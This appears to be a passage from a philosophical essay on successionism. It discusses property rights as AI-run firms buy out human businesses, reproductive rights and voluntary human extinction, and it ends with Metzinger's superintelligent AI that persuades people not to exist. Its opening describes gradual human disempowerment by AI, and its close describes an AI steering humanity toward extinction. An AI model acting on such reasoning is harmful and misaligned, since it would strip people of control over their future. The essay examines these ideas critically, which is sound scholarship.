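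Suppose a country's people justly own all its farms, factories and shops. The law also allows AI-run firms with no human shareholders to own property. These firms can run any business more cheaply than people can, so they outbid every human buyer. Ana sells them her bakery for twice what anyone else would pay and spends the money on travel and her children's education. If people sell a tenth of what they still own each year and spend the proceeds, they will own about 35 percent of these businesses after ten years, 12 percent after twenty and 1.5 percent after forty. By then AI decides what nearly every business makes and whom it hires, even though every owner sold willingly.

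Chloe refuses to sell her shop. An AI-run store opens across the street and charges half as much, her customers leave, and she has to close and look for a job with one of the firms. Nozick wouldn't think anyone had forced her. He imagined twenty-six men and twenty-six women who agree on how desirable each of them is as a partner. The most desirable pair marry, then the next, until the last two can only marry each other or stay single. He held that they still marry voluntarily, because everyone else acted within their rights, and that the same is true of a worker who must take a job or starve.

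Chloe also would not have a right to vote on the takeover just because it changed her life. The musicians in the conductor Arturo Toscanini's orchestra depended on him for their living, but Nozick thought this gave them no say over when he retired.

Some writers worry about gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI takes over work, government and culture without seizing power. One online essay against successionism argued that people are entitled to keep their own slice of the universe without proving that they would make the best use of it. A reader replied that this might not stop the AIs, because some versions of gradual disempowerment violate nobody's property rights. The example supports the reader's point, since Ana and Ben sold slices they had every right to keep.

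Nozick's theory gives some protection to people who end up with nothing. Locke thought people could claim unowned land by working on it, so long as they left "enough and as good" for others. Nozick adopted a weaker form of this condition, known as the Lockean proviso. Someone who takes a thing out of common use must compensate anyone left worse off by losing the freedom to use it. The proviso also limits what owners may do later. Nobody may buy up all the world's drinkable water, and if every other water hole in a desert dries up, the owner of the last one may not charge whatever he likes.

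AI-run firms that had bought all the land and water therefore couldn't leave people to die of thirst, or charge them everything they had for a drink. But the proviso would require little more than that. Nozick hadn't worked out the exact baseline for judging whether people were worse off, but he thought it was so low that owners would violate the proviso only in something like a catastrophe. People with steady wages and cheap food from AI-run firms would be far above that baseline. He also excluded losses from competition, so Chloe would get no compensation for her shop.

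Cohen says in *Nozick on Appropriation* that libertarianism rests on self-ownership, the idea that people rightfully own their bodies and abilities. He objects that Nozick's proviso covers people's material situation but not whether they have come under someone else's orders. This is a serious gap in a theory that starts from self-ownership. Chloe still owns herself after forty years, but she can hardly use her abilities except on terms that AI-run firms set.

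### Where Nozick draws the line

The two-threshold view distinguishes decisions about control from decisions about human existence, whereas Nozick distinguishes what a person has agreed to from what they haven't. On his view, a person's agreement matters only for things that belong to them.

| What happens | If Chloe agrees | If Chloe refuses |
|---|---|---|
| An AI government taxes her to pay for schools | Permissible | Wrong, whatever the vote |
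| An AI-run firm takes her shop | Permissible | Wrong |
| An AI-run firm attracts her customers | Permissible | Permissible |
| A doctor sterilizes her | Permissible | Wrong, whatever the vote |

The same reasoning could even let a majority decide whether someone has children. In the demoktesis story, the rights people sell include the right to decide what sexual activity they may engage in. If Chloe sold shares in the right to decide whether she has children, the shareholders could outvote her on that too, and a side constraint wouldn't stop them.

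A supporter of the two-threshold view might try to keep Nozick's protection for people's bodies and drop his protection for their incomes. This is reasonable, because the argument from separate lives is far more convincing about forced surgery than about income tax, and a taxpayer who can choose her job and her hours is in a very different position from a forced laborer. But the supporter would then need another theory to explain why a majority may take part of Chloe's wages but not her fertility, and would have to decide whether losing all say in government is more like the tax or the surgery. Nozick's theory can't settle the second question, because he didn't think people had a general right to a say in government.

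## Is there a right to continue one's lineage, and what does it cover?

Most people who reject Nozick's view of income tax would still say that nobody may sterilize Chloe, because she has a right to have children. But "a right to have children" could mean several different rights, and whether a majority may end the human lineage depends on which of them she has.

In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld complained that lawyers used the word "right" for different things, such as liberties and claims. A person has a liberty to do something when she has no duty not to do it, and a claim when other people owe her a duty. For example, she has a liberty to pick up a coin from the pavement, but a stranger who takes it first does no wrong, because she has no claim that others leave it for her.

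| What Chloe might have | What it would require of other people | Does she have it? |
|---|---|---|
| A liberty to try to have children | Nothing | Yes |
| A claim against sterilization or a ban | Leaving her body and her decision alone | Yes, outside an extreme emergency |
| A claim to a partner | Somebody having a child with her | No |
| A claim to grandchildren | Her children having children | No |
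| A claim that the species continue | Enough people going on having children | Disputed |

If Chloe is infertile or never meets anyone suitable, nobody has wronged her. Sterilizing her would violate her claim over her own body. A law that imprisoned people for having children would stop her from having a child without anyone touching her body, so she also needs a claim against others deciding for her whether to have one. Ronald Dworkin's procreative autonomy is a claim of this kind.

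A claim to a partner would require somebody to have a child with Chloe, or to provide eggs or sperm, even against their will. A claim to grandchildren would put a similar burden on her son, who has as much right to stay childless as she had to become a mother. So nobody has a right to continue a lineage, if that means a right to have it go on. Chloe may add one generation to her family if she can, and her children may decide whether to add another.

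In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler gave a good reason to take the disputed claim seriously. He imagined that the whole species had become infertile, but everyone already alive would live out a normal life. He thought many people would lose heart for projects like cancer research, which depend on there being people later to benefit. If he is right, even people who never wanted children have a large stake in others having them.

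Having a large stake in something doesn't give a person a right to it, though, and here the matching duty would require other people to bear children. Romania's communist government tried to impose something like this duty in 1966, when it banned abortion for most women to raise the birth rate. Births nearly doubled the following year, then fell back as women found ways around the law. By 1989, unsafe abortions had killed about 10,000 women. If living people are owed anything for the sake of the species, it is more likely to be tax funding for nurseries than other people's pregnancies.

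### Killing, preventing and abstaining

The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2022) observes that people who discuss how to bring about human extinction mostly think of either killing everybody or everybody choosing not to have children. He also mentions forced sterilization, for instance by a virus that damages fertility, but sets it aside. Forced sterilization needs the most attention in a dispute about consent, because it could end the lineage without killing anyone or asking anyone.

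Killing everyone would violate each person's right to life, which is enough to condemn it. Preventing births by force or law would leave people alive but violate the claims in the table, whether the government used surgery, a secret contraceptive in the water, or prison sentences for parents. If everyone decided not to have children, nobody would violate any of these claims, because nobody has a duty to become a parent.

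Billions of permissible choices can sometimes add up to a wrong, as when each motorist adds a little to the smog that makes a child ill. But each motorist does a small harm to somebody who never agreed to it. If births stopped, the last people alive would be most at risk, because they would grow old with no younger nurses or farmers. They would have good reason to make arrangements with each other, or with machines, before they all gave up on children, but none of them could demand that someone else have a baby. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns goes further and argues that an extinction everybody freely accepted need not be wrong at all.

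Persuasion doesn't violate the claims either. Knutsson argues that publishing, advising decision-makers and arguing for different spending priorities are ordinary acts, and that they remain permissible when the person doing them thinks extinction less bad than survival. By the same reasoning, a successionist who talks Ana out of having a child hasn't wronged her or Chloe, as long as he told Ana the truth. He would have wronged Ana if he had told her that a sterilizing injection was a vaccine.

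### If 99 percent stopped

Knutsson also notes that childlessness on the scale needed for extinction may be unrealistic. Even if 99 percent of eight billion people decided never to have children, and nobody pressured the rest, the remaining 1 percent would be 80 million people, about the population of Germany. Roughly a quarter of the world's people are women between 15 and 49, so if the 80 million are typical, about 20 million of them could still become mothers.

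About 2.1 children per woman keeps a population steady, so if those families averaged three, each generation would be about 1.4 times the size of the one before. The population would be back to eight billion after thirteen generations, or roughly 400 years. So even an enormous majority can't end the human lineage just by not having children itself.

The lineage could still end if the children of the 80 million felt as the 99 percent did. Suppose that in every generation only 1 percent have children, and that they exactly replace themselves. The next generation has 80 million people, the one after that 800,000, then 8,000, then 80. Chloe, who was one of the first 80 million parents, might be sad to know this. But her descendants would only have used the same liberty she had to decide whether to have children.

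If the 99 percent passed a binding referendum to end births, the law would coerce only the 80 million people who want children and anyone among the 99 percent who later changed their mind. Everyone else would have remained childless anyway.

A supporter could answer that many laws work like this. Ben may be willing to pay for a flood wall only if his neighbors have to pay too, because his own contribution won't build one. Similarly, he may be willing to give up fatherhood to make room for AIs only if everybody else does, since otherwise his large sacrifice would achieve nothing. That worry is reasonable, but he doesn't need a law to address it. He could sign a pledge that takes effect only when everyone has signed, so that if anyone refused, he would still be free to have children. He can't, however, treat Chloe's refusal as if she had failed to pay for the wall, because the wall protects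 her house, while the ban takes away something she wants and gives her nothing she asked for.

### What the law protects

The best-known American case on the right to have children is *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1942. A 1935 Oklahoma law let courts order the sterilization of people with three convictions for felonies "involving moral turpitude". Jack Skinner had stolen chickens in 1926 and committed armed robbery in 1929 and 1934. A jury had only to decide whether a vasectomy would damage his general health, and found that it wouldn't. Oklahoma's highest court upheld the sterilization order five to four.

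The Supreme Court reversed it. Justice William Douglas wrote that the case involved "one of the basic civil rights of man" and that any experiment the state conducted would do the victim irreparable injury. But he rested the decision on unequal treatment, not on a rule that no majority may sterilize anybody. Because Oklahoma had exempted embezzlers, it could sterilize a stranger who repeatedly took more than $20 from a till, but not a clerk who repeatedly took the same sum from his employer's till.

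The equal-protection reasoning in Skinner wouldn't apply to a ban on all births, because the ban would treat thieves, embezzlers and everyone else alike. H. L. A. Hart's remark about the tyrant who bans every religion is relevant here, since spreading an injury more evenly doesn't remove it. Chief Justice Harlan Stone preferred a different ground, that Skinner had no chance to show that his criminal tendencies weren't hereditary. That wouldn't help against a total ban either, because the ban wouldn't depend on heredity.

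Justice Robert Jackson came closest to the question when he wrote that there are limits to how far an elected majority may conduct "biological experiments" at the expense of a minority's dignity and natural powers. But he reserved judgment on what those limits were, because the law failed on other grounds. The Court also did not overturn *Buck v. Bell*, its 1927 decision allowing Virginia to sterilize a woman in a state institution. Thirty years after *Skinner*, in the contraceptives case *Eisenstadt v. Baird* (1972), the Court spoke more broadly of an individual's freedom to decide "whether to bear or beget a child", which would cover a universal ban much better.

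International law is worded more broadly. Article 16 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives adult men and women the right to marry "and to found a family". The Declaration isn't a treaty, but the right also appears in Article 23 of one, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In 1990 the committee that monitors the Covenant said that this right implies, in principle, the possibility of having children, and that family planning policies should not be compulsory.

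Article II(d) of the Genocide Convention (1948) covers "imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group". The measures amount to genocide only if whoever imposes them intends to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such", in whole or in part. Humanity is not one of the protected groups. A prosecutor could argue that a plan to end all births would knowingly destroy every protected group. The defense would answer that the planners did not intend to destroy any of them as such. No court has had to decide this, and the drafters had in mind persecutors who single out a particular group.

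The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, doesn't require a targeted group of that sort. Article 7 makes enforced sterilization a crime against humanity when it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population, and a government policy of committing such acts can itself be the attack. A national program to sterilize people who refused would fit well. Article 8 also makes enforced sterilization a war crime. Under the court's definition, the victim must have lost the biological capacity to reproduce without medical justification or genuine consent, and consent obtained by deception doesn't count. The definition excludes birth control that has no permanent effect in practice. A compulsory contraceptive implant might therefore fall outside it at first, but if the authorities kept the implant in place until a woman was past childbearing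 age, its effect in practice would be permanent.

### The coil campaign in Greenland

Danish health authorities ran a program of this reversible kind in Greenland, which had stopped being a colony in 1953 but was still under Danish control. From the 1960s, doctors fitted women and girls with intrauterine devices (IUDs) to bring down the birth rate. According to JusticeInfo, an inquiry published in September 2025 found that 4,070 Greenlandic women, about half of those of childbearing age, had an IUD by the end of 1970.

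Some of those women agreed to it, but nobody knows how many. The BBC's *Greenland contraception scandal victims hear Danish PM's emotional apology* (2025) reports that in more than 300 cases the inquiry examined, women and girls as young as 12 had received a coil without their knowledge or consent. The Associated Press (2025) reported that the inquiry covered 488 instances of forced contraception between 1960 and the end of 1991, including hormone injections as well as coils. International IDEA's *Prime Minister apologizes for past forced contraception policy in Greenland* (2025) describes all of an estimated 4,500 coils as fitted without information or consent, but the documented cases do not establish that many.

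The governments of Denmark and Greenland apologized in August 2025. The Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, apologized again in person on September 24 to women gathered in Nuuk. Denmark also set up a fund to compensate victims. Nearly 150 women had already sued the state, and JusticeInfo reports claims of 300,000 kroner each, or about €40,000.

Greenland's government asked legal experts whether the forced contraception campaign met the Genocide Convention's definition. According to ICTJ's *Reports Split Over Whether Forced Contraception of Greenlandic Women and Girls Constituted Genocide*, they reached different conclusions, and the government wouldn't say which it accepted. The definition depends on intent, and officials who want slower population growth don't necessarily want a people to disappear.

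The women's complaint doesn't depend on how that argument is settled. Greenlanders went on having children, so the campaign ended only the lineages of women who might otherwise have become mothers. A girl who was fitted with a coil at 12 without knowing what it was would have been just as wronged if every other woman in her town had asked for one. Her silence wouldn't have counted as agreement, because a woman who doesn't know she has a coil can't ask a doctor to take it out. By the time she learns why she never became pregnant, it may be too late to have children, and the apology came more than half a century after most of the coils were fitted.

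### A limit of one child

The right to have children may still have limits. In *One child*, an article summarizing her book, the philosopher Sarah Conly (2016) argues that nobody now has a right to more than one child. If her argument worked equally well against the first child, a majority could use it to justify banning all births.

Conly considers two ways to justify a right. One is that people need certain things for a decent life, which gives them a right to food but not to lobster and champagne. She doubts that people need children at all, since plenty of childless people flourish. Even if they do, she argues, one would be enough, because a family with one child is still a family and its parents still experience raising somebody. The other justification is autonomy, the freedom to live by one's own values. Conly replies that this freedom doesn't extend to acts that severely harm others,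 just as freedom of speech doesn't cover falsely shouting "Fire!" in a crowded theater. She thought that a world of 11.2 billion people, which the United Nations was then predicting for 2100, would bring water shortages, exhausted soil and wars over the remaining resources.

Conly's factual premise looks weaker than it did. The UN's 2024 projections have the population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. World fertility has fallen from the 2.5 children per woman that she cites to 2.3 in 2023. Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues (2025) point out in *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions* that two-thirds of people live where fertility is too low to replace the population. Many governments now worry about too few births. This doesn't refute Conly's principle, because she always said that the limit depends on circumstances.

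Because of that same dependence, the argument for a limit does not extend to abolition. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, so eight billion people would become two billion in two generations. The harm that justified the limit would shrink along with the population, and Conly says people should return to an average of two children per couple once the population is sustainable. A permanent one-child rule would take the population below 1,000 after 23 generations, or roughly 650 years. That would be slow abolition, which her argument doesn't support, since a few thousand people can hardly exhaust the world's soil.

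Her argument from basic needs also works only against additional children. She assumes that parents who lose the chance of a second child already have what matters most, but a total ban would deny people even a first. A successionist could cite her doubt that anybody needs children and say that there is no basic need to protect. The right to a first child would then rest on autonomy alone, but the successionist would still have to show that having one child per couple does devastating harm.

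Conly also limits the methods a state may use. She condemns the forced abortions and sterilizations that took place under China's one-child policy. If the only way to stop a trespasser from crossing the far corner of a field is to shoot him, she says, the owner has to put up with the trespassing. She would use education, better access to contraception, tax incentives and, if necessary, fines. She accepts that some couples would pay the fine and have a second child, because a policy can work without perfect compliance. A ban meant to end the lineage, however, would need every couple to comply, because the lineage would continue if even 1 percent paid the fine and had children.

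The Universal Declaration draws a similar distinction between limiting rights and abolishing them. Article 29 allows laws to limit rights to protect other people's rights and the general welfare, but Article 30 says that nothing in the Declaration entitles a state or group to do anything aimed at destroying the rights it lists. Lawyers could dispute whether a fine for a second child is a permissible limit, though the committee's view that family planning shouldn't be compulsory counts against such a fine. It is hard to imagine an argument for a law that would prevent anyone from ever again founding a family with children.

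### Too few to carry on

In the 99 percent example, 80 million people still wanted children. Suppose instead that only 400 do. Nobody forbids them to have children, but they may be too few for their descendants to survive.

The number of people needed to continue a lineage depends on the conditions they face. In *Minimum founding populations for the first peopling of Sahul*, Bradshaw, Ulm and colleagues (2019) modeled the first people to settle the landmass that is now Australia and New Guinea. They used birth and death rates from hunter-gatherer societies, with an average of 4.7 births per woman, and included occasional catastrophes. They found that a group needed 1,300 to 1,550 founders to keep the risk of falling below 50 people to about 10 percent over 100 generations, or around 2,800 years. The founders could arrive all at once or in groups of about 130 over roughly 700 years.

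Other estimates differ by a factor of several hundred. Most of the human ones come from people planning voyages to other stars:

| Estimate | People needed | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | 6,300 years in a spaceship, no inbreeding, strict control of births |
| Bradshaw and colleagues | 1,300–1,550 | Hunter-gatherer births and deaths, 100 generations, 10 percent risk |
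| Smith | 14,000–44,000 | Good health over five generations, at least one severe catastrophe |

The lowest figure, 98 people, comes from Marin and Beluffi (2018), *Computing the minimal crew*, which calls it a lower limit. It depends on strict limits on reproductive freedom. The ship's rules allow births only between the ages of 32 and 40, forbid relatives to have children together, and stop couples from conceiving whenever the ship is nearly full. The simulation also pairs people at random instead of letting them keep one partner. A group of 98 might survive under these rules, but its members would have to give up most of the right they were trying to exercise.

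In *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging*, Smith (2014) recommends 40,000 people as a safe number. In *Minimum viable population size*, Traill, Bradshaw and Brook (2007) compared published estimates for 212 species of animals and plants and found that the median population needed for a 99 percent chance of lasting 40 generations was 4,169. They also found no simple rule for predicting the number for any one species, so their median is only a rough check on the human estimates.

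Family size matters as well. Cuaresma and colleagues simulated populations in which women had 2.1 children on average, with the number and sex of each woman's children varying by chance. Of 100 populations, 94 died out within twenty generations and the other six kept growing. The researchers conclude that women would need more than 2.7 children on average to avoid extinction. Their model follows the descendants of a single couple, so chance would be less of a threat to a group of several hundred. Still, 400 people with modern habits and small families would be at risk of dying out.

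Even the cautious figures are tiny beside the world's population. Smith's 40,000 is one person in 200,000, and Bradshaw's 1,300 is about one in six million. Abstention alone would leave fewer than 1,300 willing people only if more than 99.99998 percent of humanity abstained. In practice, a somewhat smaller percentage would be enough, because many of the willing would be too old to have children and the rest would have to find each other.

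The 400 have lost a great deal, but the other eight billion do not seem to have wronged them. The 400's children would have few friends and hardly anyone to marry, and the 400 can foresee that their line will probably end. A right to have children may be worth little in such a world. But the remedy would require some of the eight billion to have babies they don't want, which is what Romania demanded.

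Languages die in a similar way. Cuaresma and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 40 percent of the world's more than 6,700 spoken languages could disappear within a century. The last speaker of a language has lost something nobody can give back. Her neighbors didn't wrong her by raising their children in Spanish or Mandarin, but somebody did wrong her if the language died because teachers beat children for speaking it. Similarly, the 400 would have a serious complaint if they were so few because a government had sterilized everybody else, or had exempted them from a ban that stopped millions of possible partners.

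The 400 may also be owed some help. The eight billion could leave them frozen eggs and sperm, which would largely solve the problem of inbreeding, and could let them settle together near a working hospital. This would burden the eight billion very little and might make the difference between survival and extinction. On Joseph Raz's account of rights, an interest has to be important enough to justify the burden on other people. That makes a claim to this kind of help plausible, but not a claim to other people's pregnancies.

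### What needs everyone's agreement

On the two-threshold view, ending the human lineage requires each person's agreement. This is true of a ban on having children, which would violate the claims of anyone it covered who hadn't waived them. But it isn't true of shared abstention, because Ana doesn't need Chloe's permission to stay childless, and neither do eight billion people in Ana's position, even if the species ends as a result. The view's fifth premise must therefore be narrowed. Preventing people from having children without their agreement violates their rights, but the end of the lineage violates nobody's rights unless someone brings it about in that way or by killing.

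Unanimous consent to a ban on having children is also hard to get, because about two billion people are under 15 and can't yet waive a right they aren't old enough to use. Parents can't waive it for them, just as they can't consent to having their children sterilized. Adults could stop having children, wait until the youngest person alive had grown up, and then ask everyone. But by then they would have gone nearly two decades without births, which would show that they didn't need a law to stop.

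Suppose they all agreed to a ban on having children. The ban would have no effect while everybody still supported it, because nobody would be trying to have a child. It would first matter when Ana, who voted for it at 20, changed her mind at 30. Enforcing it then would hold her to a decision about her own body that she no longer accepted, and Mill's objection to selling oneself into slavery would apply almost word for word.

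## If everyone agreed, would ending humanity be permissible?

Births could end without anyone enforcing it if people gave up having children for something they wanted more. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) imagines that we discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when the last of them dies. Parfit asks whether this would be bad, and whether they would have acted wrongly.

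Some pessimists would answer no to both questions because they think most lives contain too much suffering to inflict on anyone. Parfit found this fairly plausible for earlier centuries, but he expected our successors to be able to prevent most suffering. Some optimists, who think most lives are worth living, would also answer no because they hold that an outcome can be worse, or an act wrong, only if it is worse for someone. The thousand-year people all got the life they preferred, and the children they might have had never exist, so they aren't deprived of anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes Jan Narveson's version of this intuition, that we favor making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

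A related principle, which Parfit called the "No Complainants Claim", is that an act is wrong only if it wrongs someone. People can be wronged without being made worse off. A burglar who looks around Chloe's house and leaves everything in place has wronged her, even if she never finds out. So a defense of the thousand-year people under this principle must show both that their choice left nobody worse off and that it betrayed nobody.

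Parfit thought the optimists' principles were deeply mistaken. He imagined a woman who knows that a child conceived now would have a good life but die of a disease at forty. If she waits two months, she will conceive a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait. But if she doesn't, her child has no complaint, because this child would never have existed if she had waited. So it seems that an act can be wrong even if it is worse for nobody.

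That example is convincing about which child to have, but less so about whether to have one. Someone can think the woman should wait and also think she could not be blamed for having no children. Parfit admitted that cases involving different numbers of people raise the hardest questions.

He also proposed his own principle, that it is wrong to make things go much worse if we could have avoided this without making anyone worse off, violating anyone's rights or doing anything else objectionable. Even by this principle, the thousand-year people didn't clearly act wrongly, since each would have had to give up about nine hundred years of life to have children. By the same principle, they would have acted wrongly if they could have continued the species with almost no sacrifice, for instance if artificial wombs and capable machines could have given children a good start in life without burdening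 anybody.

### What the living could object to

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, approaches the question through T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. The objection must come from a person and rest on what the principle would do to that person. Nobody can object on behalf of the universe, or add up many small complaints to outweigh one large one.

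She considers four possible reasons against extinction:

| Reason | Who could raise it? | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Millions of people would never be born | Nobody who ever exists | No |
| Rational life and civilization would disappear | Nobody in particular | No |
| Existing people would suffer pain or die | Those people | Yes |
| Existing people would suffer psychological trauma | Those people | Yes |

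The psychological traumas could include the grief of people who wanted children, and the discouragement that Samuel Scheffler expected people to feel if no one would come after them. But people can accept such burdens, as a mountaineer accepts the cold. If everyone alive during the extinction had freely accepted the burdens it placed on them, nobody would have a reason to reject it. Finneron-Burns therefore concludes that universally voluntary extinction would not be wrong.

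Her test rules out even a painless extinction if people haven't agreed to it. If a successionist released a virus that painlessly made everyone infertile, everyone would lose a decision about their own body and family that they never agreed to give up, including people who had no plans for children. That is enough for any of them to reject a principle allowing it. Finneron-Burns also doubts that everyone would ever agree to extinction, so the case she permits may never arise.

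Other contractualists might admit the first reason in the table. Beard and Kaczmarek argue in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2019) that contractualism doesn't have to ignore people who could exist but never will. But Scanlon compares complaints one at a time, so if possible people counted, the burden to Ana of having another child would be weighed against the loss of somebody's entire life. The possible child would seem to win, and so would the next one, until Ana had a duty to bear as many children as she could. Anyone who wants to count possible people's complaints has to explain why this wouldn't follow.

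### A complaint from the dead

A unanimous decision to end humanity might wrong the dead, even if the unborn have no complaint. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard accept for the sake of argument that an act must wrong someone to be wrong. They argue that the decision would wrong earlier people who gave up their lives, health or income for later generations.

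Kaczmarek and Beard illustrate the idea with a liver transplant. Suppose Ana, who owes Ben nothing, has a dangerous operation to give him part of her liver, and he then ruins it by drinking. He has harmed himself, but he also seems to have wronged Ana, even if she never hears about it. They call their explanation the Unfinished Business Account. If someone makes a great sacrifice, beyond what duty requires, because she reasonably thinks it will let another person achieve a greater good, that person wrongs her by failing to promote that good.

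Most of our ancestors wouldn't qualify. They had children for their own reasons, or fought because an army had conscripted them. But some would, such as Jesse Lazear, an American army doctor who died of yellow fever in 1900 while trying to find out how it spread, apparently after letting an infected mosquito bite him. His work helped save a great many people.

Finneron-Burns answered Kaczmarek and Beard in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021). She first objects that they are ambiguous about what it means to realize the benefits of a sacrifice. If the benefit of Lazear's sacrifice was that people stopped dying of yellow fever, they have already received it, and an end to births in 2150 wouldn't take it back. Unlike Ben, who ruins the liver Ana gave him, a childless generation doesn't ruin anything for the patients who recovered in 1910. Lazear's sacrifice would remain incomplete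 only if its benefits included the lives of people born after 2150.

Her second criticism, about those later lives, is that Kaczmarek and Beard need existential benefits, which are benefits a person gets from coming into existence, but simply assume that they exist and matter. Someone who gets a new liver is better off than he would have been without it, but nobody is better off than he would have been if he had never existed, because there would have been no "he" to compare. Still, the assumption isn't absurd, since many people are glad to be alive.

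In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard defend their account against both criticisms. If they are right, agreement among the living could never be enough. Ana could release Ben from his obligation while she was alive, but nobody can ask Lazear to release us from ours. The account also creates a problem for the first half of the two-threshold view. People have died for the right to vote, and a majority that gave up elections for good would squander their sacrifices too.

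### Value without a complainant

Some philosophers think the end of humanity would be a serious loss even if nobody living, dead or unborn could complain of it. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Johann Frick argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. He points to people's capacity for language and reason, sensitivity to moral reasons, art and science, and sense of history. If he is right, the thousand-year people let something precious disappear.

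Frick doesn't think this commits us to creating as many people as possible. Finneron-Burns agrees that somebody can want the Great Sphinx of Giza to last without wanting more Sphinxes. But she thinks humanity is more like a forest. Every tree eventually dies, so anyone who wants the forest to last has to keep planting trees and say how many make a forest. A government can also preserve the Sphinx by paying masons from ticket sales, whereas preserving humanity places the burden on the people who go through pregnancy.

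Frick's reason for continuing applies to a flourishing humanity, and he says it doesn't require people to carry on in misery. According to a Queen's University summary of his work, Owen Clifton finds utilitarianism weak at explaining why losing a utopia would be so much worse than losing a dystopia, since a dystopia with enough people could contain more total happiness.

*Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) builds on a remark by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who thought it would be a shame for humanity's exciting story to stop while some of its long-term endeavors were incomplete. This argument is not about debts to the dead. Knutzen distinguishes projects people can only carry on from projects they can bring closer to completion. Art may be of the first kind. Picasso reportedly said after visiting the cave paintings at Lascaux that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. Science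 aims to understand nature, and later generations can get closer to that goal.

Knutzen argues that this progress matters apart from any happiness it brings. Suppose humanity could either last a very long time with little cultural change, or last a shorter time and reach its full potential. The average person is equally well off in both futures, so the longer one contains more total well-being. Knutzen still thinks the shorter one would be more meaningful and that this gives us some reason to prefer it. Ending hunger is more urgent than launching another space probe, but unlike such progress, it isn't a reason to keep having children, because nobody would go hungry if there were no people.

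Knutzen argues that science can be worthwhile even if it makes nobody happier, because people can take part in it, care about it and share in its success, as the first runner in a relay shares in the win. Knutzen contrasts this with people passing lights to one another to form a beautiful pattern visible only from space, where nobody will ever see it, and agrees that this would be a waste of time.

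A successionist could use the relay analogy as well. If AIs completed a theory of physics that humans had begun, those humans would still share in the success, as the early runners on a winning relay team do. An AI could also have most of the capacities on Frick's list. Both arguments therefore count heavily against leaving an empty planet, but much less against leaving the work to capable machines, unless part of the value lies in humans doing it. Neither argument establishes how strong our reason to continue is. Knutzen claims only that unfinished projects give us some reason to go on, so universal childlessness could be regrettable without being wrong.

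### The case for a freely chosen end

Émile Torres, with some qualifications, thinks extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of dying out is bad. Torres calls this an equivalence view. On this view, extinction would be horrific if an AI killed eight billion people, because the process would be horrific. It would not be bad at all if people everywhere freely decided to have no children and nobody suffered or died early as a result. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick took the opposite view in 1874. He wrote that it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" if everybody refused to have children, though he saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy.

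Antinatalists, who think it is wrong to have children, go further than Torres, and many of them would welcome human extinction. Häyry and Sukenick (2024), in *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, say that voluntary extinction shouldn't trouble us very much. They argue that life involves suffering and has no built-in purpose to make up for it. Having children gives many people's lives meaning, but Häyry and Sukenick think this is only because adults taught them to want children before they were old enough to think about it. They consider this teaching manipulative and conclude that parents corrupt themselves morally by taking part in it.

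Other antinatalists argue that nobody agrees to be born. If birth required the child's permission, the two-threshold view would be backwards, since continuing the species would need a consent that nobody could give. Häyry and Sukenick find this argument too complicated to rely on. It also has an obvious difficulty, because before conception there is nobody whose wishes the parents could override. For the same reason, it is hard to see how people who never exist could complain about not being created. But people who do exist can complain if their parents knowingly gave them a wretched life.

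The philosopher Toby Handfield gives a different reason to take a voluntary ending seriously. He thinks the main reasons to prolong the species will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. Impartial reasons may also favor survival for a while, but he expects them eventually to favor ending the species, which could leave our descendants with a tragic conflict between those reasons and their own attachments. If he is right about where the main reasons come from, much of the case for continuing would already be gone if everyone freely agreed to be the last generation, because they would presumably have few projects left that needed successors.

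### Who counts as everyone?

Extinction would be universally voluntary only if everyone alive while it happened agreed to it, and it would take about a century. Around 360,000 babies would be born on the day of the vote, and some of them would be among the last people on Earth. Children too young to vote would have the most at stake, because they might grow old after there were no nurses left, whereas a sixty-year-old voter would die before then.

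Parents and guardians already make serious decisions for people who can't make their own. Where the person once had settled views, doctors and courts often ask the proxy to choose as that person would have chosen. This might work for some of the more than 55 million people who have dementia, though few of them will have told their families what they thought about the future of the species. It can't work for a baby, who has never had a view, so the proxy has to choose whatever is best for the child.

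Suppose Parfit's treatment worked only on children under five. Chloe might reasonably accept it for her son because he would gain nine hundred years of life, much as parents accept cancer treatment that may leave a child infertile. If it worked equally well at twenty, she should wait and let him decide. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this a child's right to an open future, in which parents hold some of the child's rights in trust until the child can use them.

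Chloe's son would gain nothing from a plan to end births so that AIs can have better lives. If she accepted it for him, she would be giving up his interests for somebody else's benefit, which a proxy normally has no authority to do.

If the adults simply had no more children, he and the other children would still grow up able to have families. The lineage would end only if they also chose not to, and kept to that choice for about fifty years, until the youngest girls were past childbearing age.

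Some plans for ending humanity would create more people who never agreed to it, and they would be born when the end was already under way. David Benatar, an antinatalist, worries that the final generation would have miserable lives with nobody to look after them. He allows that creating some new people might be justifiable so that the population could shrink gradually.

People can also change their minds. If Ben takes Parfit's treatment at 20 and longs for a child at 300, he has lost something important, but nobody has wronged him. A surgeon likewise doesn't wrong a man who understood his vasectomy and later regrets it. But if scientists discovered how to restore fertility, Ben's neighbors couldn't use the old agreement to keep the cure from him, just as they couldn't hold Ana at 30 to a ban she voted for at 20.

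### When the adviser is an AI

In 2017, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagined a superintelligent AI that cared about people, studied their lives, and concluded that it would be better for them not to exist. Such an AI might be able to convince people of this rather than force them.

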